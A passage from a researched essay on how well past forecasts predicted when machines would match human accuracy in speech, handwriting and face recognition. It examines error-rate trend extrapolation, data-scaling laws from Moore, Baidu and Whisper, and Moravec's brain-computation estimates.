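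Careful curve fitting would not have given the right date either. These calculations take 5.9%, Microsoft's figure for human error, as the target:

- A forecaster in 2000, who knew that error had fallen from 43% to 19.3% in five years, would have predicted 2003 from a straight line and 2007 from a constant halving time.
- If the best error rate in 2010 was about 14%, the halving time since 1995 gives about 2022.
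- The halving time since 2000 gives about 2037.

A forecaster at the time would more likely have used the older figure of 4% for human error, which moves the 2007 date to 2010 and the 2022 date to 2027. The true date of 2016 lies within the range of these forecasts, but the range is 34 years wide, and the data available in 2010 gave no reason to favour the middle of it.

### Trends across many tests

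The scale of the chart can also create a false plateau. In a 2017 post, srconstantin plotted records in several fields and at first concluded that image recognition was slowing down. The plots showed raw accuracy, which has to flatten as it approaches 100%. In a correction, srconstantin noted that on a logarithmic scale of error, progress in the ImageNet contest was roughly steady from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

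The same post said speech recognition was still far from human accuracy, and gave 6.3% as the best Switchboard error rate of 2016. Microsoft had announced 5.8% that October. When a field moves this quickly, a forecaster using data a few months out of date can predict that machines will reach human accuracy when they already have.

A single test rarely has enough records to show how progress normally behaves, so some researchers have pooled many tests. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks. They measured error in log odds, the logarithm of the error rate divided by the accuracy. On this scale, a fall from 2% to 1% counts for about as much as a fall from 20% to 11%. Their model predicts the size of each improvement from the number of records so far:

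$$\log(\text{size of improvement } n) = \alpha + \beta \log n + \text{random error}$$

Each benchmark gets its own α, but the model assumes that these values come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a benchmark with only three or four records also draws on data from the others. The researchers estimated β at about −0.57, which makes the tenth improvement typically about a quarter the size of the first. For a program with 10% error, a typical first improvement would reduce the error to 8.2%, and a typical tenth improvement would reduce it only to 9.5%.

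They then hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and used the model to predict it. Its average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. This is a real gain, but the baseline was weak because every hidden result was an improvement, so a forecast of no change was certain to be wrong. The model for these benchmarks also measures progress in records instead of years, so it can't give a date for human-level performance. The researchers did model the timing of records for speedruns, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, but only tested forecasts over short periods such as eight weeks.

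If β is below −1, improvements shrink so quickly that their total is limited, and error settles at a floor. Otherwise, the improvements add up without limit and error approaches zero. An estimate of −0.57 therefore gives no sign of a floor. Erdil and Sevilla still suspect that most benchmarks have one and that the data come from too early a period to reveal it.

Another reason for caution is that a rival model predicted the hidden results almost as well, with an average error of 10.8%. In that model, each improvement is smaller than the last by a fixed proportion, so the total improvement is limited and the model does imply a floor. The data were not enough to show which model is correct, mostly because no benchmark had more than 13 improvements.

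The model is more informative about how often large jumps occur. It implies that an improvement about ten times the size of recent ones should happen roughly once in 50 records. If such jumps are independent, a benchmark that goes through a dozen records has about a one-in-five chance of at least one. A forecaster following speech, faces, handwriting and print should therefore not have been astonished to see a jump in one of them, but could not have predicted which one, or when, by averaging past progress.

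Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to measure progress across the whole field with one index, built from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset. The index rises when a program sets a new record and when researchers introduce a new test. It has doubled every two and a half to three years, while the number of AI papers has doubled about every ten years.

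This steady growth is little help in forecasting when machines will match people on a particular task. Douglas and Verstyuk note that scores on an individual benchmark have an upper limit, whereas their index can keep growing because new tests keep being introduced. Progress in recognising speech on telephone calls could stall for a decade while the index doubled three times.

### Does it work once machines are fairly good?

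In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extending a trend is often the more reliable way to forecast progress on tasks that programs already do with some minimal competence. For tasks they can't do, or do very badly, he prefers to reason from the difficulty of the task, using the human brain's resources and the available training data as a guide.

Erdil's main evidence is a list of capabilities that trend-followers missed. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out question answering, image generation and programming, all prominent by 2025. Erdil also points out that when programs score close to zero on a test, a straight line through their results can put success decades or centuries away, although scores have repeatedly risen much faster than that.

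Recognition of isolated handwritten characters fits the first half of his rule well. On the MNIST digits, the best error rate fell from 0.7% in 1995 to 0.4% in 2003. If it had kept halving at the same pace, it would have reached the estimated human error rate of 0.2% in 2013. A program came within 0.03 percentage points of that rate in 2012. For Chinese characters, extending the trend in the 2011 and 2013 contest results puts the match with human readers in early 2015, and a program passed them in May of that year.

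These successful forecasts depend on which data are used. srconstantin starts the MNIST series in 1998, when the best error rate was still about 0.7%, and starting there moves the forecast from 2013 to 2009. A software mistake affected one team's results in the Chinese contest, and using the corrected results moves that forecast to early 2014. Errors of one or four years are still much smaller than those of the speech forecasts.

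Telephone speech is harder to reconcile with the rule. By 2000 programs got about four words in five right, which seems minimally competent, yet the forecasts missed by 6 to 21 years unless the forecaster happened to pick the right stretch of data. With faces, the 2002 forecast of 1% error was fourteen years late, while the trend up to 2010 predicted the average rate over the next eight years fairly well. Erdil doesn't say how competent a program has to be. Without a threshold set in advance, a forecaster can easily excuse a failed forecast by deciding afterwards that machines couldn't really do the task.

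The distance to the human baseline may explain these results better than how good the programs already were. The digit forecast needed one more halving of the error, and the Chinese forecast needed less than half of one. Speech needed between 1.2 and 1.7 halvings, and the face forecast of 2002 needed more than four. Good programs tend to be close to the human baseline, so a trend has less time to change before they reach it.

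Reading whole pages of unfamiliar handwriting fits the second half of Erdil's rule more closely. Specialised programs made many errors on this task, and the large improvement of 2024 came from general-purpose language models. Extending the specialised programs' error curve would have given no reason to expect that improvement.

The method can't be used for printed pages, because the tests of the 1990s included no human baseline for the programs' error curve to cross.

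## How much training data would it take to match people?

Forecasters can extrapolate error rates against the amount of training data as well as against time. Roger Moore, of the British company 20/20 Speech, did this for speech recognition in *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), and again with more results in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003). In the 2003 paper he estimated that a program would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recorded speech, or 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening, to make almost no errors.

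### Moore's calculation

For the machine side, Moore used experiments by Lamel, Gauvain and Adda, who trained a broadcast-news transcription program on larger and larger collections of recordings. An automatic recogniser wrote the training transcripts, so nobody had to type them.

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate (WER) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 26.4% |
| 17 | 25.2% |
| 28 | 24.3% |
| 76 | 22.4% |
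| 140 | 21.0% |

When Moore plotted these results against the logarithm of the hours, they fell almost on a straight line. On such a line, every tenfold increase in data removes the same number of percentage points. Using only the first and last results, that number is

$$\frac{26.4 - 21.0}{\log_{10}(140/8)} \approx 4.3$$

Cutting the error rate from 21% to 5% takes another 3.7 tenfold increases in training data, to about 0.7 million hours. Cutting it to zero takes 4.8, to about 10 million hours, which is the top of Moore's range. In another version of the experiment, Lamel and colleagues used closed captions to filter the automatic transcripts. The error rates were lower but fell at almost the same pace, and that line reaches zero at about 3 million hours.

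Moore had much less data on how much speech people hear. A Dutch study suggested that a baby hears about 20 minutes of speech addressed to it each day, or 120 hours in the first year. Recordings of 42 American families gave a figure of about 800 hours a year for a toddler. He found no data on adults, so he assumed two hours a day of listening in conversation and 3.7 hours of radio and television, or about 2,000 hours a year. He estimated that a person hears a total of 1,000 hours of speech by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty.

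Moore also wrote that children recognise speech well by the age of ten. His programs needed 60 to 1,000 times as much data as the 10,000 hours of speech a ten-year-old has heard. With only 10,000 hours, they would still have had an error rate between 10% and 20%.

Moore concluded that collecting more recordings would not be enough. In 2003 he wrote that "what is needed is a change in approach that would alter the slope". In 2001 he had called for "more structured models" that would get more out of the data researchers already had.

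### How much the choice of curve matters

A straight line isn't the only curve that fits Lamel's results. In a power law, multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplies the error by a fixed factor. The power law through the results at 8 and 140 hours is

$$E(m) = 21.0\left(\frac{m}{140}\right)^{-0.08}$$

where *m* is the number of hours and *E* is the WER in per cent. Each tenfold increase in data now removes 17% of the remaining errors. When the error rate is 26%, that is about 4.4 percentage points, almost the same as on the straight line. When the error rate is 10%, it is only 1.7 points. The power law therefore takes about 9 billion hours to reach 5%, roughly 13,000 times as long as the straight line.

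These results are not enough to choose between the two curves. Between 8 and 140 hours, the curves never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, and both pass within half a point of every measurement. The straight line fits slightly better, but it gives a negative error rate beyond 10 million hours. The power law may also be too optimistic. Adding an error floor of 2% raises its estimate of the hours needed to match people from 9 billion to about 200 billion.

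The newer results in the 2003 paper gave reason for caution about the straight line. In one series, the program learned from properly labelled recordings, starting with only about ten minutes of speech.

| Hours of training speech | WER |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% |
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 33 | 20.7% |
| 67 | 19.1% |
| 123 | 18.0% |

Between 0.2 hours and 1 hour, error fell at a rate of 28 points per tenfold increase in data. Between 1 and 33 hours the rate was 8 points, and after that it was less than 5. A straight line fitted to all five results reaches zero error at only about 2,700 hours. Moore took his figures of 600,000 to 800,000 hours from this newer set of experiments. They seem to come from lines through just the last few results, although the paper doesn't mention leaving any out.

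The choice of results matters nearly as much as the choice of curve. These are the hours needed for a WER of 5%:

| Results used | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 140 hours | 0.7 million | 9 billion |
| 33 and 123 hours | 70,000 | 21 million |

All four answers come from one research group's work on the same kind of recording, yet the largest is more than 100,000 times the smallest.

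### Learning curves for neural networks

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu measured how the error of neural networks falls as training data increases in translation, language modelling, image labelling and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They shuffled each dataset and cut it into pieces, each about twice the size of the last. For each piece, they searched for the network size that did best. The work took the equivalent of about 50 years on a single graphics processor.

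In all four fields, error followed a power law over a wide range:

$$\varepsilon(m) \approx \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

Here *m* is the amount of training data, α depends on the task and the design of the network, and β is a negative exponent that sets how quickly error falls. With very little data, the networks did no better than guessing, so the curve starts flat. Hestness and colleagues expected it to flatten again at an error floor, partly because some labels are wrong, but they didn't reach one on any real task. Theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but most of the measured ones lay between −0.07 and −0.35, and nobody could explain why.

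For speech, Baidu used 11,940 hours of transcribed English from the work on Deep Speech 2. The exponent for the character error rate was −0.299, so halving the error took about ten times as much data. With the exponent of −0.08 from Lamel's results, it would take nearly 6,000 times as much. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Baidu counted character errors, left out the separate language model and let the network grow with the data. But the difference is so large that the change from older statistical methods to neural networks probably explains a good part of it.

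The size of a network also limits how much it can gain from more data. A network with 1.7 million adjustable connections, or parameters, stopped improving at around 170 hours of speech, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. When more data stops helping, the reason may only be that the network is too small.

Baidu tested two quite different network designs on speech and found the same exponent for both, which went against Moore's hope that better methods would change the slope. The better design in each field made fewer errors at every amount of data, but further data cut the error no faster, and Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent.

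*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) used these curves to project how much data and how large a model it would take to reach ambitious targets. For speech, it projected that cutting the character error rate (CER) from 9.5% to 4% would take 33 times as much data and a network with 6.6 times as many parameters, or about 727 million in total.

The constants printed in the paper don't give 33. With an exponent of −0.291, the required increase in data is

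$$\left(\frac{9.5}{4}\right)^{1/0.291} \approx 19.5$$

Putting the printed value of α into the formula gives about 19 times as much data. With 33 times the data, the CER would fall to about 3.4%, well below the target. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for word-level language modelling, translation and image labelling, so the speech figure is probably a mistake or based on constants different from those printed. With 19 times the data, the network would have to be about 5 times as large.

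The projection started from 425 million characters of transcript, about as many as you would expect from the 11,940 hours of speech in the earlier experiment. If both used the same collection, the projection is roughly 230,000 hours with the corrected figure, or 390,000 with the published one.

Despite the paper's title, it is not clear that a character error rate of 4% would be better than human. The paper cites Microsoft's 2017 work on Switchboard for that target, but Microsoft's headline result of 5.1% is a word error rate. The paper also gives no human score on Baidu's recordings. The projection is therefore better read as an estimate of the resources needed to reach a chosen error rate than as a forecast of when machines would match people.

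### How much speech the successful programs heard

Whisper large-v3, the program that matched or beat British listeners in noise, learned from more than 500 years of speech, or about 4.4 million hours, according to UZH. OpenAI's documentation, *Whisper large-v3*, gives 5 million hours. One million of those hours came with transcripts of uneven quality, and an earlier version of Whisper transcribed the other 4 million. Lamel and colleagues had also used a recogniser to write training transcripts, but their collection was less than a thirty-thousandth of the size.

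| Listener or program | Hours of speech |
|---|---|
| Lamel's largest collection, 2000 | 140 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 960 |
| Ten-year-old (Moore's estimate) | 10,000 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 11,940 |
| Eighty-year-old (Moore's estimate) | 150,000 |
| Whisper, 2022 | 680,000 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5 million |

Training collections doubled about every 22 months between Lamel's 140 hours and the 680,000 hours of the first Whisper models. A forecaster in 2000 who had known this could have used Moore's calculation to predict when error on broadcast news would fall to 5%. The straight line would have given 2022, and the power law about 2047.

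OpenAI collected the 680,000 hours from internet recordings that already had transcripts, and filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). To see how much the amount of data mattered, the researchers trained the same medium-sized network on random samples of the collection and averaged its error over 12 English tests.

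| Hours in the sample, all languages | WER on English |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

These results can be used to test both curves on a modern program. Suppose a forecaster had only the results up to 13,621 hours. A straight line through the first and third would reach zero errors at about 47,000 hours, and a power law through them would predict an error rate of 1.7% for the full collection of 681,070 hours. The actual error rate was 10.9% at 54,486 hours and 9.9% for the full collection, so both forecasts were far too low.

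Radford and colleagues suggest that the program may have been close to human accuracy on these tests, leaving little error to remove, or that the network was too small or trained too briefly to use all the data. Some evidence supports the first explanation. On 25 recordings that included broadcasts, meetings and phone calls, four professional transcription services were less than one percentage point better than the largest Whisper model.

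Later versions also improved slowly. OpenAI reports that large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than its predecessor, which was trained on about a seventh as much data. If data were the only difference, the exponent would be between −0.05 and −0.11. That is about as shallow as the slope in Lamel's results and much shallower than Baidu's −0.299.

### Does this vindicate Moore?

The 5 million hours used to train Whisper large-v3 fall within Moore's range of 600,000 to 10 million, but this looks like a coincidence. Moore was estimating how much data the methods of 2000 would need to make almost no errors on broadcast news. Whisper used different methods and matched people on a different test, where both still made errors. The range also depended on a straight-line extrapolation, which neither the 2002 results nor Whisper's learning curve supports. A power law would have given an estimate in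 the billions of hours, which would now look far too high.

The listening test doesn't show that 5 million hours were necessary, either. The base version of Whisper did worse than people in Patman and Chodroff's *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (2024) after training on 680,000 hours of speech. But it also had only 74 million parameters, compared with about 1.5 billion in the large version, and size makes a big difference in hard conditions. According to *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, echo alone added 2 to 16 percentage points to Whisper's WER, depending on the size of the model. A large model trained on 680,000 hours might have matched the listeners too.

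Moore's conclusion has held up better than his number. Deep Speech 2 was trained on about 10,000 hours of speech, roughly as much as a ten-year-old has heard. Its word error rate on clean audiobooks was 5.3%, slightly below the 5.8% its makers measured for people. Moore's 2001 paper had estimated an error rate of 12% for that amount of data. Audiobooks are easier than broadcast news and the human figure was lenient, but the result still suggests that new methods made far better use of the data than the old ones could have.

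He was wrong about what the new methods would look like, because the networks that succeeded had less built-in structure than the programs he was criticising, not more. OpenAI chose a standard design for Whisper so that any gains would come from the training data. More data was also a large part of the solution, because the internet supplied free transcripts.

The extra data mostly helped programs cope with a wider range of speech. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 program specialised for audiobooks. Both had a WER of 2.7% on clean audiobooks. Across a wide set of English tests, the specialist averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. On Switchboard, the specialist had a WER of 28.3% and Whisper 13.8%. They argue that programs could beat people on one test and do badly elsewhere because most programs had trained on hundreds of hours of that test's kind of recording, while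 people usually take a test without such practice. About a thousand hours may be enough to match people on a single kind of clear speech, but the programs that came close to people across many kinds needed hundreds of thousands.

### When more of the same stops helping

If extra data helps by adding variety, then more recordings of the same kind should help less and less. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OWLS*, with a family of speech models covering 150 languages. They increased the training data for a model with 1 billion parameters from 11,250 to 180,000 hours, all drawn from the same mixture of sources. For languages such as Korean, Polish and Dutch, error hardly changed after about 22,000 hours. Adding another 180,000 hours from a different source sharply reduced error in those languages.

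The extra data barely improved their largest model, with 18 billion parameters. Its WER on clean audiobooks stayed at 2.0%, and its error on Korean fell only from 15.2% to 15.0%.

Hours of training data are also an unreliable guide to accuracy when comparing languages. In Whisper, the WER for a language halved with every 16-fold increase in training data, and the amount of data accounted for 83% of the variation between languages (on logarithmic scales). In OWLS, it accounted for only about half. Chen and colleagues suggest spelling as one reason, since Spanish and Italian, which are spelled much as they sound, often had lower error rates than English or French with less data. Model size was a far better predictor, accounting for about 95% of the variation within a single language. Enlarging the model from 0.25 to 9 billion parameters cut the average WER on six English tests from 12.1% to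 6.3%.

Speech researchers now often fit a power law with a floor, the form given in *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025). This form is more realistic than either of the curves fitted to Lamel's data, but its floor is as hard to estimate from early results as it was for the curves of error over time.

### Learning from speech alone

Moore noted that children have a harder task than his programs did, because nobody gives them transcripts. Self-supervised learning comes closer to a child's situation. In wav2vec 2.0, for example, the network is given part of a recording and must pick the true continuation from several false ones, as *BabAR* (2026) explains. This training works with any recording, and afterwards the network needs far fewer transcripts to learn to transcribe speech. One such program, after training on a million hours of recordings without transcripts, reached a WER of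 1.4% on clean audiobooks.

Some researchers train language models on speech without using any text. They train one network to turn sound into a sequence of discrete units, a little like letters, and a language model to predict the next unit. *SpidR* (2025) introduced a network for the first step, and language models trained on its units did better than those trained on units from wav2vec 2.0. *GSLM2* (2026) then measured how the error of such models falls as the hours of training speech increase, using tests such as telling real words from invented ones and choosing the sensible ending to a story.

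The exponent was −0.040 with the original SpidR units and −0.055 with an improved version. Changing the language model mainly shifted the curve down, with an exponent of −0.060. So a better way of turning sound into units changed the slope, which is what Moore had asked for and Baidu had been unable to find. But ten times as much speech still removes at most about 13% of the remaining errors, compared with half in Baidu's transcription experiment. On the story test alone the exponent was −0.116, so extra data helped these models most where meaning mattered.

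### How much less data do people need?

Newer estimates of how much speech children hear are close to Moore's 800 hours a year. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) uses a figure of about 1,537 words an hour from adults speaking to the child, or 561,000 a month. At Moore's speaking rate of 120 words a minute, that is about 930 hours a year. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) cites 13,000 words a day, or about 660 hours a year at the same rate.

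In the 2026 estimate, a child one standard deviation above the middle hears 1.7 times as much speech as a typical child. The totals also depend on whether they include speech that isn't addressed to the child. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which warns that its estimates are rough, assumes that a little under two-thirds of the speech around an infant is addressed to the child. Including the rest would raise the totals by more than half.

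By these figures, Whisper large-v3 was trained on about 500 times as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard. The people it was compared with were older, though. On Moore's assumptions, a 25-year-old has heard about 40,000 hours, which cuts the ratio to 125. Whisper's training data also included many other languages. Of the 680,000 hours used to train the first models, about 440,000 were English speech with English transcripts, or 11 times what a 25-year-old has heard. Those models came close to professional transcribers on the 25 recordings.

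Counting only audio makes the older programs look more efficient than they were. Lamel's program also had a language model built from more than a billion words of text. At Moore's estimate of 14 million words a year, an adult would take about 70 years to hear that many. When the researchers cut the text to 1.8 million words, the error rate after training on 135 hours of untranscribed speech rose from 23.4% to 37.4%. Hours of audio also leave out some of the help children get, such as seeing who is talking and what they are talking about.

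The kind of speech matters as well as the amount. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) describes an earlier model that learned from 4,300 hours of recordings made around young children at home and did much better on tasks involving children's speech than models that had learned from adult speech. BabyHuBERT itself used 13,000 hours of recordings. A ten-year-old has heard about that many hours of speech, but day-long home recordings also contain plenty of silence and noise. BabyHuBERT was built to work out who is speaking, so it doesn't show whether a program could learn to transcribe speech from a child's experience.

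Children's learning may also not follow a power law. Under a power law, the program learns less from each additional hour of speech than from the hour before. The 2026 study of word learning found that children learned new words faster as they heard more, while language models did not.

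## How much computing power were these tasks thought to need?

Forecasters can also ask how fast a computer must be to see, hear or read like a person. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the human eye and estimated that matching a whole brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Two decades later, Hestness and colleagues estimated that training a speech recogniser to reach a target error rate would take about three months per pass through the data on one specialised processor.

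Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the speed a machine needs while it does the task. Hestness and colleagues estimated the computation needed for training, which developers do before anyone uses the program. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into every robot.

### From the retina to the whole brain

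Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function was fairly well understood and robot vision programs did something similar. His calculation had four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
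3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that gave it the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

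The fourth step is the least certain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains how his estimate grew. In the 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got the equivalent of 1 million MIPS. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 million. He later got 100 million by scaling by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

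The argument also includes no separate figure for recognising words or faces. The estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina covers only detecting edges and movement, while the estimate of 100 million MIPS covers everything a person does. A recognition task presumably needs an amount between the two, but the higher estimate is 100,000 times the lower.

Speed also matters less when the result isn't needed immediately. A 10 MIPS computer can do the retina's work on a stored photograph, but it takes a hundred times as long. A slow computer can likewise read a scanned page or transcribe a recording overnight.

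### What happened as computers got faster

Moravec also argued from history, claiming that AI programs had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers. A vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track a complex grey patch at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS.

He saw the same pattern in reading. At the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, good programs appeared that could read most printed and typewritten text. These programs used detectors for parts of letters that engineers had built by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Handwriting recognisers, which the US Post Office used to sort mail and Apple built into its Newton handheld computer, developed in a similar way.

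For speech, his example was Sphinx II, which a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with signal-processing circuits that added another 100 MIPS, and it could recognise several thousand words from any English speaker. It was trained on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers.

Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones. They moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing about $10,000. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

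The timing fits but doesn't show that computing speed was the cause, because Sphinx II also had far more recorded speech to learn from than earlier programs, and methods were changing too. The examples are also of programs that had become useful, not programs that matched people. Speech programs of the 1990s still made about ten times as many errors as human listeners, so we can't take 100 MIPS as the speed needed for human-level transcription.

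### Whose computer set the pace?

The journal published Moravec's article with readers' comments and his replies. The economist Robin Hanson (1998, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*) asked whose computer mattered for progress in AI. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the fastest machine any AI researcher could use, Moravec had to show that this machine had also stayed near 1 MIPS. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

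Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that the Connection Machine had been little help. In 1992 he had tried to run a robot mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. The processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation.

Moravec made a simple model to answer the point about dismissing researchers. In it, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would achieve human-level AI in year 20. Dismissing half of them and doubling the others' computing power brings the date forward to year 19. Keeping only ten, with a supercomputer each, brings it forward to year 14, but only if those ten can make every necessary discovery themselves. He doubted that they could, because progress takes a lot of trial and error and some luck.

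This is a large concession to Hanson's point, since the number of people experimenting also affects the date. Hanson answered that the model needed a rule for how the rate of successful experiments depends on both computers and researchers. Without one, a forecaster can't tell how much sooner a faster computer would produce the result. Moravec accepted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still thought computing power determined the rate of progress at the time.

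### Were these fields a fair sample?

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought slow computers were holding those fields back. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge programs contained. If they were right, the fields Moravec cited would improve with faster computers, but the rest of AI might not.

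Moravec replied that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by studying only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human skill is unconscious and needs enormous processing power and stored knowledge. This explains why he expected other fields to need fast computers, but it isn't evidence that his examples were representative. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge, Moravec said only that larger systems would need much more experimentation and data collection.

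The objection is weaker against forecasts about speech, faces and writing, because those are the fields where even the sceptics thought speed mattered. But speed was not necessarily the only limit on these fields in 1990. Whisper, for example, also depended on a huge collection of transcribed recordings.

### Was the retina a good yardstick?

Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. The retina is a thin, highly optimised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing for its size. He also preferred to compare numbers of neurons, and estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that 100 million MIPS might be too low by a factor of 10 or 100. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by his neuron ratio gives only 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which suggests that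 the 100 million figure is too high.

Sandberg's other calculation gave a higher figure of 10 billion MIPS. He estimated that groups of neurons in the cortex have about $10^{14}$ links between them, each carrying about 100 signals a second, and he counted one instruction per signal. His two estimates differ by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000.

Moravec defended scaling by volume. He argued that evolution could make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should have maximised computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He accepted that his figure could be too high if the retina is unusually efficient, or too low if the need to be transparent had limited the retina's efficiency.

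Wlodzislaw Duch objected that speed is necessary but not sufficient. He pointed to the fifth-generation computer project, which had emphasised the number of logical inferences its machines would make per second and achieved little. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had gone further and argued that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Both sides were partly right about speech recognition, because neural networks needed much faster processors than McCarthy's generation had, but speed alone had not made the older statistical methods succeed.

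Dan Clemmensen, an engineer, questioned the assumption that AI would run on general-purpose computers. He suggested adding reprogrammable chips that could do specialised work, as Deep Blue's chess chips did. Moravec replied that the advantages of specialised hardware were often temporary, although he named graphics hardware as a good example of where it helped. Graphics hardware proved more important than either suggested, because researchers later trained deep networks on graphics processors.

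### Working back from an error rate

Hestness and colleagues did not need an analogy with the brain. For speech, their learning curves called for a network with 727 million parameters to reach the target error rate. They then measured how much arithmetic smaller networks did during training. Once a network was fairly large, the arithmetic grew in proportion to its parameters, and for speech it came to about 775 operations per parameter for each recording. If the processor handles 128 recordings in each training step, one step takes

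$$775 \times 727\text{ million} \times 128 \approx 72\text{ trillion operations}$$

The step also moves about 2.8 trillion bytes to and from memory. A processor can calculate and move data at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the run time:

$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{0.8 \times \text{peak arithmetic speed}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}}{0.7 \times \text{peak memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

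The factors of 0.8 and 0.7 are there because processors rarely reach their advertised speeds. The researchers applied the rule to a processor much like Nvidia's V100, which can do 15.67 trillion operations and move 898 billion bytes a second. The arithmetic takes about 5.8 seconds and the memory traffic about 4.5, so the arithmetic determines the total time. A chip with much faster arithmetic but the same memory would still take about 4.5 seconds.

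One pass through the projected 14 billion characters of transcript takes about 1.4 million steps, or 93 days. With the work divided among about 100 processors, it takes less than a day. The total is about $10^{20}$ operations.

The estimate also assumes unlimited memory, but this hardly matters for speech because the network needs about 30 gigabytes and the processor has 32. The assumption about arithmetic speed is more optimistic. When the researchers modelled a language network in more detail, they allowed for the repeated fetching of data that doesn't fit in the processor's fast on-chip memory. The processor then ran at 46% of its peak speed instead of 80%, and at 34% when they divided the work among 1,024 processors. If speech training also ran at 46%, a pass would take about 160 days on one processor.

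Training usually takes more than one pass, which would lengthen the total. But the published data projection seems too high. Correcting it gives a smaller dataset and a smaller network, which cuts the time for one pass from 93 days to about 41.

Hestness and colleagues made no estimate for faces. Their nearest case was labelling photographs by what they show, which needed a network of almost the same size and 84 days for each pass. They thought the speech and image targets might not be far out of reach, but a single pass for language tasks would take about 40 to 9,600 years on one processor.

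### What the successful programs took to train

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the total number of arithmetic operations used to train many well-known programs, known as their training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that developers often don't report this figure directly, and that for some older programs it counts whole-number operations. The table includes the projection by Hestness and colleagues for comparison.

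| Program | Year | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM print recogniser | 1963 | $2.2 \times 10^{7}$ |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 1998 | $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| IDSIA committee of networks, handwritten digits | 2011 | $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ |
| DistBelief speech network | 2012 | $3.1 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Projected speech network, one pass | 2019 | $1 \times 10^{20}$ |
| wav2vec 2.0, large version | 2020 | $3.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
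| Whisper | 2022 | $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose | 2024 | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ |

The 2011 digit committee came close to the estimated human error rate on MNIST. Training it took almost 19,000 times as much arithmetic as training LeNet-5, but the processor in the Hestness example could do that arithmetic in a little over an hour.

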